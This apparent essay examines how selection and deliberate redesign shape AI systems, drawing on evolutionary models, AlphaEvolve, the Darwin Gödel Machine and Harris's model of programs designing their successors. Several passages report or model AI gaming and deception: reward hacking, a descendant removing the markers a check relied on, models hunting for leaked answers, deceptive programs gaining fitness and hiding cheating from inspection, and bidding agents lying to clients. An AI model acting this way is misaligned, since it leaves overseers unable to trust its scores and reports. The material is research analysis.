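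Haldane counted the deaths needed to replace one variant with another. The simplest case is a population of clones, which is also the closest to software. If the favoured variant has a share p and an advantage s, about s(1 − p) of the population dies each generation because it lacks the variant, and the variant's share rises by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the rise in share cancels s and gives 1/p deaths for each unit of share gained. Over the whole replacement, the deaths add up to ln(1/p₀) times the population, where p₀ is the variant's starting share.

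The deaths therefore total 9.2 times the population size for a variant that starts at one in ten thousand, and 13.8 times for one that starts at one in a million. Unless selection is very strong, its strength barely changes the total, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation over more generations. Nearly all of the deaths occur before the variant reaches half the population.

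Haldane took it that, in sexually reproducing species, replacing one gene variant with another typically requires selective deaths totaling 30 times the population size. He also thought that a species could seldom sustain selective deaths of more than about 10% of the population per generation. At that rate, each replacement takes 300 generations, so two species that differ in 1,000 genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge.

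The best-known objection to Haldane's figure of 300 generations is that he compared the average individual with an ideal one that carries every favourable variant, and such an individual need not exist. With 30 variable genes there are more than a billion combinations, and *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* points out that the best one is normally absent from the population. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) describes how Warren Ewens redid the calculation using the fittest individual likely to exist in a population of a million. For variants with a 1% advantage, the minimum interval between substitutions fell from 300 generations to about 20.

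Others questioned whether selection causes additional deaths. If a wood has room for a hundred moths and a thousand hatch, nine hundred will die whether or not the survivors are better camouflaged. Under this "soft" selection, fitness differences matter only when individuals compete for limited places, and replacing one variant with another causes few or no extra deaths. Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, accepts this but argues that a changing climate or a new predator can kill badly adapted individuals even when there is room for them.

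Nunney simulated populations that had to keep replacing genes to survive in a changing environment. With ten new mutations per gene in each generation, a population could replace seven genes every 40 generations. A population of 10,000, with one new mutation per gene every ten generations, barely reached Haldane's rate, and one of 5,000 needed about 700 generations per gene. Small populations did worse because they kept losing favourable variants by chance while the variants were still rare.

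One part of Haldane's argument still holds despite these objections. A population can replace its losses only if its members produce more offspring than it needs. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein showed separately that if each adult leaves k offspring before selection, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations apart. With Haldane's assumptions, k is 1.1 and the minimum interval is 97 generations. But the 10% figure behind that value of k was a guess. Matheson and colleagues tested it on data from 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, under eight growing conditions. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. This range shows that 10% is not a general ceiling, but it doesn't establish what is typical in nature, because the plants grew in an experiment.

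These limits should not slow software much. A company can offer any number of copies for each place in the market, and if k were 1,000, the same formula would give an interval of just over one generation. Selection between AI companies is also mostly soft, because a model loses customers when they prefer a rival model.

Selection is wasteful when nobody directs it. While a favoured variant is rare, most of the places that open up go to other individuals of the old type, so by Haldane's count the population has to turn over about fourteen times before a variant that starts at one in a million replaces the old type. A market would be as wasteful if dissatisfied customers chose their next model in proportion to how common each model already was, but customers who can recognise the better model need to switch only once.

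## How much faster deliberate redesign can be

Selection is slow partly because it has to replace one design with another. An owner who works out why a rival's model does better can change its own model, improving every copy at once. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao use a single mathematical model to compare how long a population takes to adapt to a sudden change in its environment by selection alone, by selection plus learning that offspring inherit, and by a mechanism in which agents also generate and test variants of themselves.

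### Growth regret

In each generation of the model, the environment is in one of two states, shared by everyone, and each individual takes one of two actions. Action *a* succeeds in the first state and action *b* in the second. An individual leaves *m* offspring if its action succeeds and none if it fails. Suppose a company's customers want only coding help in some quarters and only writing help in others, and a copy set up for the wrong task earns nothing. If the company sets up every copy for coding, it goes bankrupt in the first writing quarter, so it does better to split its copies between the two tasks.

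Let p be the probability of the first state and f the fraction of a lineage that takes action *a*. The lineage grows by a factor of m·f in the first state and m·(1 − f) in the second, so its average logarithmic growth is

ln m + p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f equals p. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should take action *a*. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses with any other f its growth regret:

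p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The same expression appears in information theory as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The lineage's mix of actions works like a forecast of the environment, and regret is the growth the lineage loses because the forecast is wrong. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the regret.

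In the simulation, p moves permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. Nearly the whole population still has an f of 0.40, so its regret is 0.081, which means it grows about 8% less per generation than it could. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new optimal f. To cut regret to 1% of its initial value, the population's average f has to rise to about 0.58.

### Three mechanisms

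Under the Darwinian mechanism, both lineages keep their behaviour and only their shares change. Under the Lamarckian one, named after the naturalist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, the lagging lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each generation. The simulation uses 10%, so f goes from 0.40 to 0.42 and then to 0.438.

Under the agent-directed mechanism, the lagging lineage generates one or more variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and one half in the simulation. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes 10% of the remaining gap.

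For each mechanism, Lo and Zhao derive the long-run rate at which regret shrinks per generation. For selection, the rate is twice the initial regret of the lagging lineage. For inherited learning, it is −2·ln(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes. Search adds 2G to the rate for inherited learning, where G is the average logarithmic reduction in the gap due to the best variant. The table gives these rates and the average times from 200,000 simulated histories.

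| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to cut regret to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.162 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| With inherited learning | 0.211 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.824 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Generating more variants helps, but each added variant helps less. Five per generation cut the time to reach 1% from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty cut it to about 3.7. No number of variants could cut it below three, because the best variant can close at most half of the gap. If variants cost money, the cheapest number to generate depends on how much of the gap each could close. When a variant costs 5% as much as a round of learning, the best choice in this example is five. If a variant could close at most 0.5% of the gap, not searching at all would be cheapest.

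### Why selection starts so slowly

Selection takes more than six times as long as inherited learning to reach 1%, even though their long-run rates are similar, mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Its odds relative to the lagging lineage rise by half when the first state occurs (0.60/0.40) and fall by a third when the second does (0.40/0.60), so one fall cancels one rise. The first state occurs six times in ten, which gives the adapted lineage an average of one net rise every five generations. It needs 23 net rises to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, which takes 115 of the 145 generations.

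Each further tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 28 generations. If nobody starts with the new behaviour, selection can never produce it, since the model has no mutation. Learning avoids the delay because the lagging individuals can improve without being replaced.

If the adapted lineage instead started as half the population, selection would need about 40 generations to remove 99% of the regret, only about twice as long as learning. Redesign therefore has the largest advantage over selection when the better design is very rare or doesn't exist yet.

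### From generations to clock time

In the simulation, selection takes 145 rounds of copying and redesign takes 6.2 rounds, a ratio of about 23. However, a redesign and a round of copying may take different amounts of time. If each redesign takes more than about 23 times as long as a round of copying, redesign is slower than selection overall.

| One round of copying takes | Selection needs | Redesign is faster if each one takes less than |
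|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | about a day | 3.9 hours |
| A day | 145 days | 23 days |
| A month | 12 years | 23 months |

In this example, even slow redesign would be faster than selection between companies, where customers may take months to switch. Redesign could be slower than selection among programs that copy themselves onto spare hardware every few minutes. The ratio also depends on the adapted lineage's starting share, and falls to about six if that lineage starts with half the population.

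### What the lead depends on

Inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, so the simulation's 10% is just enough. At 1%, learning takes 223 generations to reach the target, longer than selection without any learning. Slow learning holds the population back because it makes the lagging lineage almost as fit as the adapted one while still leaving it some way from the optimum. Selection then has little difference in fitness to act on. Search doesn't need to pass this threshold here. A single variant per generation adds 0.61 to the long-run rate, almost four times the rate of selection alone.

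A more doubtful assumption is that every variant moves towards the new optimum, and chance affects only how far. If half of the variants moved away from the optimum and the evaluator rejected them, adaptation in the same model would take nearly ten generations instead of 6.2. A good evaluator can therefore offset much of the effect of a designer often choosing the wrong direction.

But the model also assumes an outside evaluator that always identifies the variant closest to the optimum, so the agent doesn't need to know where the optimum is. In a market, this evaluator would be someone who could tell, before launch, which of several designs would do best against rivals.

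The model leaves out some things that would favour redesign. Its designers never get better at designing, although AI systems that help build their successors might. The environment also changes only once. If it changed again after 100 generations, selection would still be well short of the target, while redesign would have spent more than 90 of those generations close to it.

### Searching for the wrong target

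Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. It picks the variant closest to that target, and learning moves towards it too, while actual reproduction still depends on the true optimum. They prove that the lineage approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Generating more variants gets it there sooner, and the evaluator scores this movement as progress.

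The harm from a wrong target depends on where the target lies. If the true optimum is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the lineage's regret falls from 0.081 to 0.005 and stays there, so the lineage still gains most of what it could. If the target is 0.30 instead, regret rises to 0.192, and the lineage would have done better not to search.

Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because a lineage that has kept the true optimum outgrows the misdirected one. The long-run rate of correction is twice the regret at the wrong target, so small errors take longest to correct. If the better lineage starts at one in 10,000, it needs about 50 generations to reach half the population when the wrong target is 0.30, and about 1,800 when it is 0.55, or 150 years with monthly generations. A small error does less harm in each generation, but a lineage that makes one could lead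 the market for a very long time.

The correction also works only if someone has kept the right behaviour. If every company redesigns its models to score well on the same faulty test, there may be no better-adapted rival for selection to favour.

### AI systems that redesign programs

Several AI systems now work much like the agent-directed mechanism. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind built to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores new versions. Language models read earlier programs and their scores, then propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then stores it in a database that it draws on for later proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this loop to natural selection and the scoring function to fitness, although the selection here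 is planned.

AlphaEvolve's best-known early result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. AlphaEvolve reached it through 15 successive edits. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It needed thousands of proposals per problem, whereas its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller language models, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it helped in a small way to speed up the development of its own successor.

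In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent edit its own code. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so the agent could change only its tools and its way of working. The system tested each new version on coding tasks and archived every version that could still edit code. It chose parents from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

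Two comparisons indicate where the gains came from. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When each version could build only on the latest one, a single bad edit made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents. Natural selection as Elster describes it does not allow such temporary losses, but an archive lets a search return to a design that looks worse and build on it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a score for a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

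Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tests also gets better at improving itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested this directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², rewrites an AI agent that does machine-learning research. It ran for eight days without human help, proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score on tasks with hidden test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749, and the new agent matched or beat it on four outside benchmarks. However, the engineers' agent proposed the rewrites, so the eight-day result depended on those two years of work.

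The team then tested whether an improved agent was also better at proposing rewrites. They compared the best agent from the first half of the run with the engineers' agent in that role, over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. With so few runs, the result neither confirms nor rules out that self-improvement speeds itself up, and Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive test would cost too much.

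AIDE²'s results also bear on the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction, since only about 7% of its proposals beat the best version so far. Suppose the same share of variants helped in Lo and Zhao's model, the evaluator rejected the rest, and there was no learning. With one variant per generation, redesign would need about 116 generations to cut regret to 1%, not far below the 145 that selection needs. This comparison is rough, because a rewrite can improve on its parent without beating the best version, and noisy grades can hide an improvement. Testing variants in parallel would restore most of redesign's lead. With thirty at a time, nearly nine in ten generations would include at least one that helped. So the speed of redesign depends heavily on how easily designers can test their ideas.

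The run also produced some evidence about wrong targets. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs called kernels, then checked whether the gains survived when the kernels ran inside a larger program. The rate of reward hacking, in which the measured speed improves without a matching real gain, fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. These figures come from only 38 test cases. AIDE² graded its agents on data they couldn't see, which may have favoured real improvements, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrites lowered the rate. By contrast, Lo and Zhao note that one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that a check relied on.

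### Blind mutation and plain sampling

Researchers can test how much deliberate variation contributes by replacing a language model's edits with random ones. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports such a test for a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The blind version replaced a random piece of the formula with another random piece. Over five runs on each of two data sets, it produced less accurate formulas than the version that used the language model's edits.

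In another comparison, blind mutation did better on one measure. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared ways of designing codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects candidates without a language model, scored 1,037 for the total amount of information its codes could hold. The language model's search scored 704, despite using 213,000 evaluations to the genetic algorithm's 14,000, and random sampling scored about 299. However, the language model found codes that withstand more errors, while the genetic algorithm, which had no feedback on that property, did not. Both results show that the value of deliberate variation depends on the problem and on what the search rewards.

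Language models may also propose less varied designs than blind mutation does. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation showed no comparable convergence. Designers who keep returning to the same few ideas could improve a design quickly and then stall, which may be why many of these systems include an archive or another way to preserve variety.

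It's also unclear how much the evolutionary part of these systems contributes. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on two tasks when it gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier results. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. The first, which asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random sample of its earlier working programs, regardless of score, and asks for more, matched or beat it on six. Each method had $20 per problem, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each, so a larger budget might give a different ranking.

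The choice of what to search mattered more than the search method. On one problem, every method lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. This suggests that much of the speed of AI-assisted redesign comes from what the language model already knows and from how people set up the problem.

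Gideoni and colleagues also found that noisy tests lead to poor choices. They studied automated searches for ways to combine several language model calls on competition mathematics. The searches picked designs that had scored well over three evaluations, partly by luck. On new problems, these designs did worse than a majority vote among several answers. An evaluator with the right target can therefore still choose badly if it tests too little.

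### The pace of redesign

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the Gemini calculation from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the same system, says the human effort took weeks. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, its store of recently used data, a task that had previously taken people months. These are a company's accounts of its own successes, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

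Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising the AI model Claude, translated a whole program, about 535,000 lines of code, into another programming language in 11 days. By the ratio from the simulation, a redesign that takes 11 days stays ahead unless a round of copying takes less than about half a day. But a translation has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should do what the old one did.

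When the goal is less clear, working out what to ask for can take longer than the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. A fair estimate of redesign time has to include this work, at least the first time someone tackles a problem.

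### Results that take years to check

All of these systems depend on fast, automatic tests. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each AlphaEvolve candidate, and this work can be split across machines. They exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Proofs suit this kind of search especially well. Lo and Zhao cite a September 2026 OpenAI announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed proof that solutions can break down under smooth external forces. They spent another 17 hours converting the proof into a form that a computer could check and checking it.

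No test of that kind exists for long-run competitive success. Whether a design's lineage will still be growing in ten years depends on how rivals respond and how customers' needs change. If each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds had to wait for a quarter's sales figures, the two-week run would take 20 years. Testing many designs at once would help only partly, because later designs build on the results of earlier ones, as in the 15 successive edits behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result.

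Companies therefore redesign their products using measures they can check quickly, such as benchmark scores or how many users return the next day. If such a measure differs from what keeps a lineage growing over a decade, faster redesign takes the company to the wrong target sooner, and the mistake may take years to show up in the market.

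## What selection favours when AIs design their successors

A search like AlphaEvolve runs for a limited time, and then someone takes the best program it found. If AI systems went on designing successors indefinitely, a system's influence would depend less on its own score than on how its descendants turned out. Harris has modelled this process mathematically.

### A tree of programs

Biological mutations are mostly small, and later mutations can undo them. An AI that writes its successor can change almost everything in one step, and there are so many possible programs that a lineage would practically never return to an earlier one. Harris therefore arranges programs in a tree with no paths back to earlier programs. The first program is the root, and each program branches into the successors it might propose.

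In each generation, people decide how much computing power a program's successors get relative to the program's own. This ratio is the program's fitness, f. The program determines what those successors are, proposing a particular one with probability Q. If the program occupies y machines in one generation, that successor will occupy Q·f·y machines in the next. For example, if a program with a fitness of 1.2 occupies ten machines, its successors get twelve, and a successor that it proposes three quarters of the time gets nine of them.

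People can refuse to run a successor that a program proposes, but they can't choose which successors it proposes. Harris treats the proposals as a mechanical consequence of the program's code and attributes no intentions to the program.

### The lineage exponent

Suppose the root proposes two designs, A and B, equally often. A has a fitness of 3 but designs poor successors, and every later program in its line has a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but every later program in its line has a fitness of 2.

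| Generations after A and B appear | Machines running A's lineage | Machines running B's lineage | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% |

Anyone who compared the two designs after one generation would have backed A. To capture B's advantage, Harris defines the lineage exponent, which is a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. Let Z(s) be the number of machines running a program's descendants after s generations, for each machine that ran the program itself. The lineage exponent is

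g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.

For A, Z(s) stays at 3, and 3^(1/s) approaches 1 as s grows. For B, Z(s) is 2^(s−1), so g is 2. One can also calculate g by taking the average fitness within the lineage in each generation and then the geometric mean of those averages over time. If one lineage has a higher exponent than all its rivals together, its share approaches 100%, however far behind it starts. (Some lineages have no exponent because their growth never settles down, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.)

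A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because its lineage includes theirs. The exponent therefore never rises along a line of descent, and once it falls below the root's, that line's share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and each program has one better and one worse successor. The first step changes fitness by ½, and each later step changes it by half as much as the one before. A program reached by one step up and then one step down has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the root's. But its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while those of the program reached by two steps up can approach 2. In the long run, only the line that improves at every step keeps a share of the population.

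Selection in this model acts on skill at designing as well as on present performance. Suppose every program in one lineage has a fitness of 3, but half of the successors it proposes don't work, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. A lineage with a fitness of 2 whose proposals work 90% of the time grows by a factor of 1.8 and takes over. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest", in which a less fit type wins because mutations do its offspring less harm. Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed it.

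Experiments can test how often present performance misleads in this way. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* discusses an experiment by Woods and colleagues on two strains of bacteria. The strain that eventually lost was 6.3% fitter at the start, but after the two had evolved separately for 883 generations, the eventual winner was 2.1% fitter. The pattern recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment. Such reversals may be exceptions, since *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely, though not entirely, predicted which yeast strains did well later. Selection can also favour adaptability directly. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced bacteria to alternate between two ways of living, and one lineage evolved a stretch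 of DNA that mutates easily and works as a switch between them.

When coding agents rewrite their own code, an agent's present performance is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents with the best result that any of each agent's descendants achieved, and found correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. A score that pooled the results of an agent's descendants did better, at 0.51 to 0.87, even after the researchers removed the results most closely tied to the outcome. When this pooled score guided the search, the final agent solved only two more of 60 tasks than the one produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine's method (56.7% against 53.3%), but the search used less than half the computing time.

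Agents also differ in how often they produce a successor that works. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) looked at runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. When each agent edited itself, 49% of attempts yielded a working agent, and the rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made every edit, the rate was 33% and fell from 42% to 23%. If two lineages were otherwise equally fit, one with a 49% success rate would grow about 1.5 times as fast in every generation as one with a 33% rate.

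### Why fitness need not rise

B could overtake A only because the root proposed both. Suppose instead that each program proposes exactly one successor, so the tree is a single line. Each generation then consists of one program, however unfit it is. If fitness halves every generation, average fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no competing programs. In the Price equation, the selection term would be zero and the entire decline would come from the transmission term.

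An AI might deliberately design a successor worse than itself. Harris points out that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards later success, as in Elster's indirect strategies. It might also happen by accident, since a program might be good at its work but bad at design. In practice, a search that follows a single line of descent does badly even if nobody intends a decline, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did without its archive.

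Branching alone doesn't make fitness rise reliably, because every branch in the model can decline. The population also needs some way to keep the fitness it has already reached.

### Locking

Harris's solution is a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η > 0 of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness in the tree also has an upper limit f\* that programs can reach or approach, average fitness converges to f\*.

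The proof works by comparing growth rates. Suppose f\* is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9. Everything else in the population falls into one of two groups:

- Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by at most 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, which leaves at most 1.8.

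The rest of the population therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Locked programs with a fitness of, say, 1.95 grow by a factor of 1.95 and never lose members to other designs, so they eventually take over. The same argument works for any threshold just below 2, so average fitness must approach 2. This may take a long time. With growth factors of 1.95 and 1.9, locked programs would need about 177 generations to go from 1% of the population to half.

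A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. That successor may design poor successors of its own, so average fitness can keep fluctuating. Harris proves only that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η·f\*, which in this example is 0.2, a tenth of what locking guarantees.

Under locking, nearly all programs in the population end up being ones that no longer redesign themselves. Improvement can continue, because a shrinking minority of unlocked programs may keep finding slightly better designs, and locked copies of those designs then replace the older ones.

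The limit on fitness is essential because without it, a new design may be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the locked programs from earlier generations, and most of those offspring may be failures. With an η of 0.1, programs with zero fitness could repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population, even as average fitness climbed without limit. People who allocate computing power could avoid this by capping how much any program's successors receive.

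### Usefulness and catastrophe

Fitness is the computing power that people award to a program, but people want programs to be useful. Harris lets usefulness vary among equally fit programs and writes μ(f) for their average usefulness at fitness f. If μ changes smoothly with fitness and stays within finite limits, then under locking and bounded fitness the expected usefulness of the population converges to μ(f\*).

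The fittest programs need not be very useful. Suppose usefulness rises with fitness up to 1.5, but beyond that point programs gain fitness only by flattering their users, so usefulness falls. Selection will carry the population past 1.5 to the highest fitness it can reach, and people will end up with less useful programs than they had earlier.

The result also requires that no program can do unlimited harm. "Almost all" programs converge to f\*, but new failures may keep appearing among the rest. Suppose each ordinary program adds 1 unit of usefulness and one in a million is a failure. If each failure does 1,000 units of harm, the average hardly changes, but if each does 10 billion, the average falls to about −10,000. In Harris's extreme case, a single program with zero fitness counts as infinitely bad, so even a small chance of one makes expected usefulness infinitely negative. Selection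 can make dangerous programs rare, but it can't rule out the first one, because people learn that a program is unfit by running it.

### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing able successors. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population approaches the highest reachable level of both.

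Suppose ability can contribute at most 1.2 to a program's fitness and deception at most 0.3. The best honest program then has a fitness of 1.2, while an equally able deceptive one has 1.5. The ratio of the deceptive program's share to the honest one's grows by a quarter each generation, so the deceptive program goes from 1% of their combined share to half in about 21 generations. Evaluators who reward ability don't prevent this, because the most successful programs are both able and deceptive.

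The result depends heavily on deception and ability being independent. If each 0.1 of fitness gained through deception lowered ability by 0.2, the fittest program wouldn't deceive at all. If it lowered ability by only 0.05, the fittest program would deceive as much as possible. If evaluators caught most lies and cut the liars' computing power, deception would reduce fitness and selection would remove it.

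Experiments suggest that approval often, but not always, rewards deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on whichever sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims or populist rhetoric, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. After one kind of training, the audience preferred Qwen's posts to those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of such comparisons, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The models learned from approval within a single round of training, so the experiment is evidence about what evaluators reward, not about how lineages compete.

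### Objective criteria

Harris suggests reducing the selection for deception by allocating computing power according to performance on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. A program gains nothing by persuading people if their opinions don't affect its score. Harris accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but argues that this wouldn't specifically favour deceiving people.

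A fixed task may also measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao's theorem about wrong targets applies no matter how objective the evaluator is. Such targets are hard to avoid. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no substitute measure is safe from reward hacking. It also cites a benchmark on which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, raised the rate of reward hacking from 0.6% to 13.9%.

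In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models in an environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly every model still searched for them instead of working out the solution, mostly on the hardest problems.

Automated tests don't fully remove the reward for deception either. One descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a check by removing the markers that people relied on to detect invented results. No person judged it, but its score would have misled anyone who read it. If people also look for cheating and shut down the programs they catch, human judgement becomes part of selection again, and a program gains fitness by hiding its cheating.

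Revising the test criteria over time might work better than choosing one objective task and keeping it. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose beliefs each had a test score and a true value. Even when scores and values had a correlation of 0.8, repeated testing could make some deceptive beliefs universal. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined better evaluators, tests that adapted and a supply of new beliefs.

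Only someone who controls the computing power can select models by objective criteria. In an open market, customers' opinions help determine which models spread, and many of the qualities they pay for have no objective test.

### Designers that ignore their rivals

The main gap in the model is that a program's proposed designs depend only on its own code, so programs can't plan strategically or respond to what rivals or people are doing. Harris acknowledges this gap, as well as the lack of communication, coalitions and programs that merge code from several parents.

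The model can treat a program's foresight about its own edits as an improvement in its proposals. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tested a method that predicts how an edit will affect a coding agent. In the median run, the average share of tasks that descendants solved rose from 17.0% to 29.5%. In Harris's terms, a lineage with this ability would have a higher exponent.

Foresight about rivals is harder to add because a design's fitness then depends on which other designs are in the population. Suppose a flattering model beats a candid one, a model that exposes flattery beats the flattering one, and the candid model beats the exposing one because it is cheaper to run. No design is then the fittest, so the market may cycle among the three instead of converging on one. A locked copy would also no longer be guaranteed constant fitness, since rivals could study it and design against it.

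In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts from a client who saw only their public claims. Each agent could revise its strategy once after seeing its rival's moves and the outcome. With no instructions about honesty, the agent based on GPT-5 went from winning 6% of bids to 48%, and the share of its statements containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and deceived more. Because the agents could revise only once, the experiment can't show where a longer contest would end. The client also had no way to check claims or remember who had lied.

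Longer foresight could change several of Harris's conclusions. Fitness would be less likely to decline along a single line of descent, since a designer that expected a worse successor could keep the current version. Deception might become harder to remove, because a program that anticipated an inspection could behave honestly until it was over. In the model, people fully control fitness, but programs with longer foresight might weaken that control by influencing how people allocate computing power.

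But foresight would also make threats effective. In Harris's model, a penalty for deception works only by reducing the computing power of programs that deceive, so it has no effect until people detect the deception and impose the penalty. A designer that expected deception to be caught and penalised might build an honest successor before anyone had to impose the penalty.

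## Selection among firms whose managers plan ahead

Harris's programs cannot respond to their rivals, but company managers constantly do. They study competitors, forecast demand and deliberately choose their products, although nobody decides which companies will survive. Economists were arguing about how unplanned selection acts on deliberate designs long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Selection on realised profit

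Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a manager who is unsure about the future cannot follow the rule of maximising profits, which textbooks usually assume firms follow. Suppose one product is equally likely to earn $10 million or lose $4 million, and another will certainly earn $2 million. The first earns more on average, $3 million, but it might ruin the firm. The manager cannot choose between them just by aiming to maximise profits.

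Alchian suggested looking at results instead. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not find the best possible course of action, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone is slow.

To isolate this effect, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be the next day, even though no traveller planned anything. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, even though no driver had changed route.

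The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Every manager in an industry might truthfully report that they haven't changed their workforce in response. But firms that already used less labour per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway.

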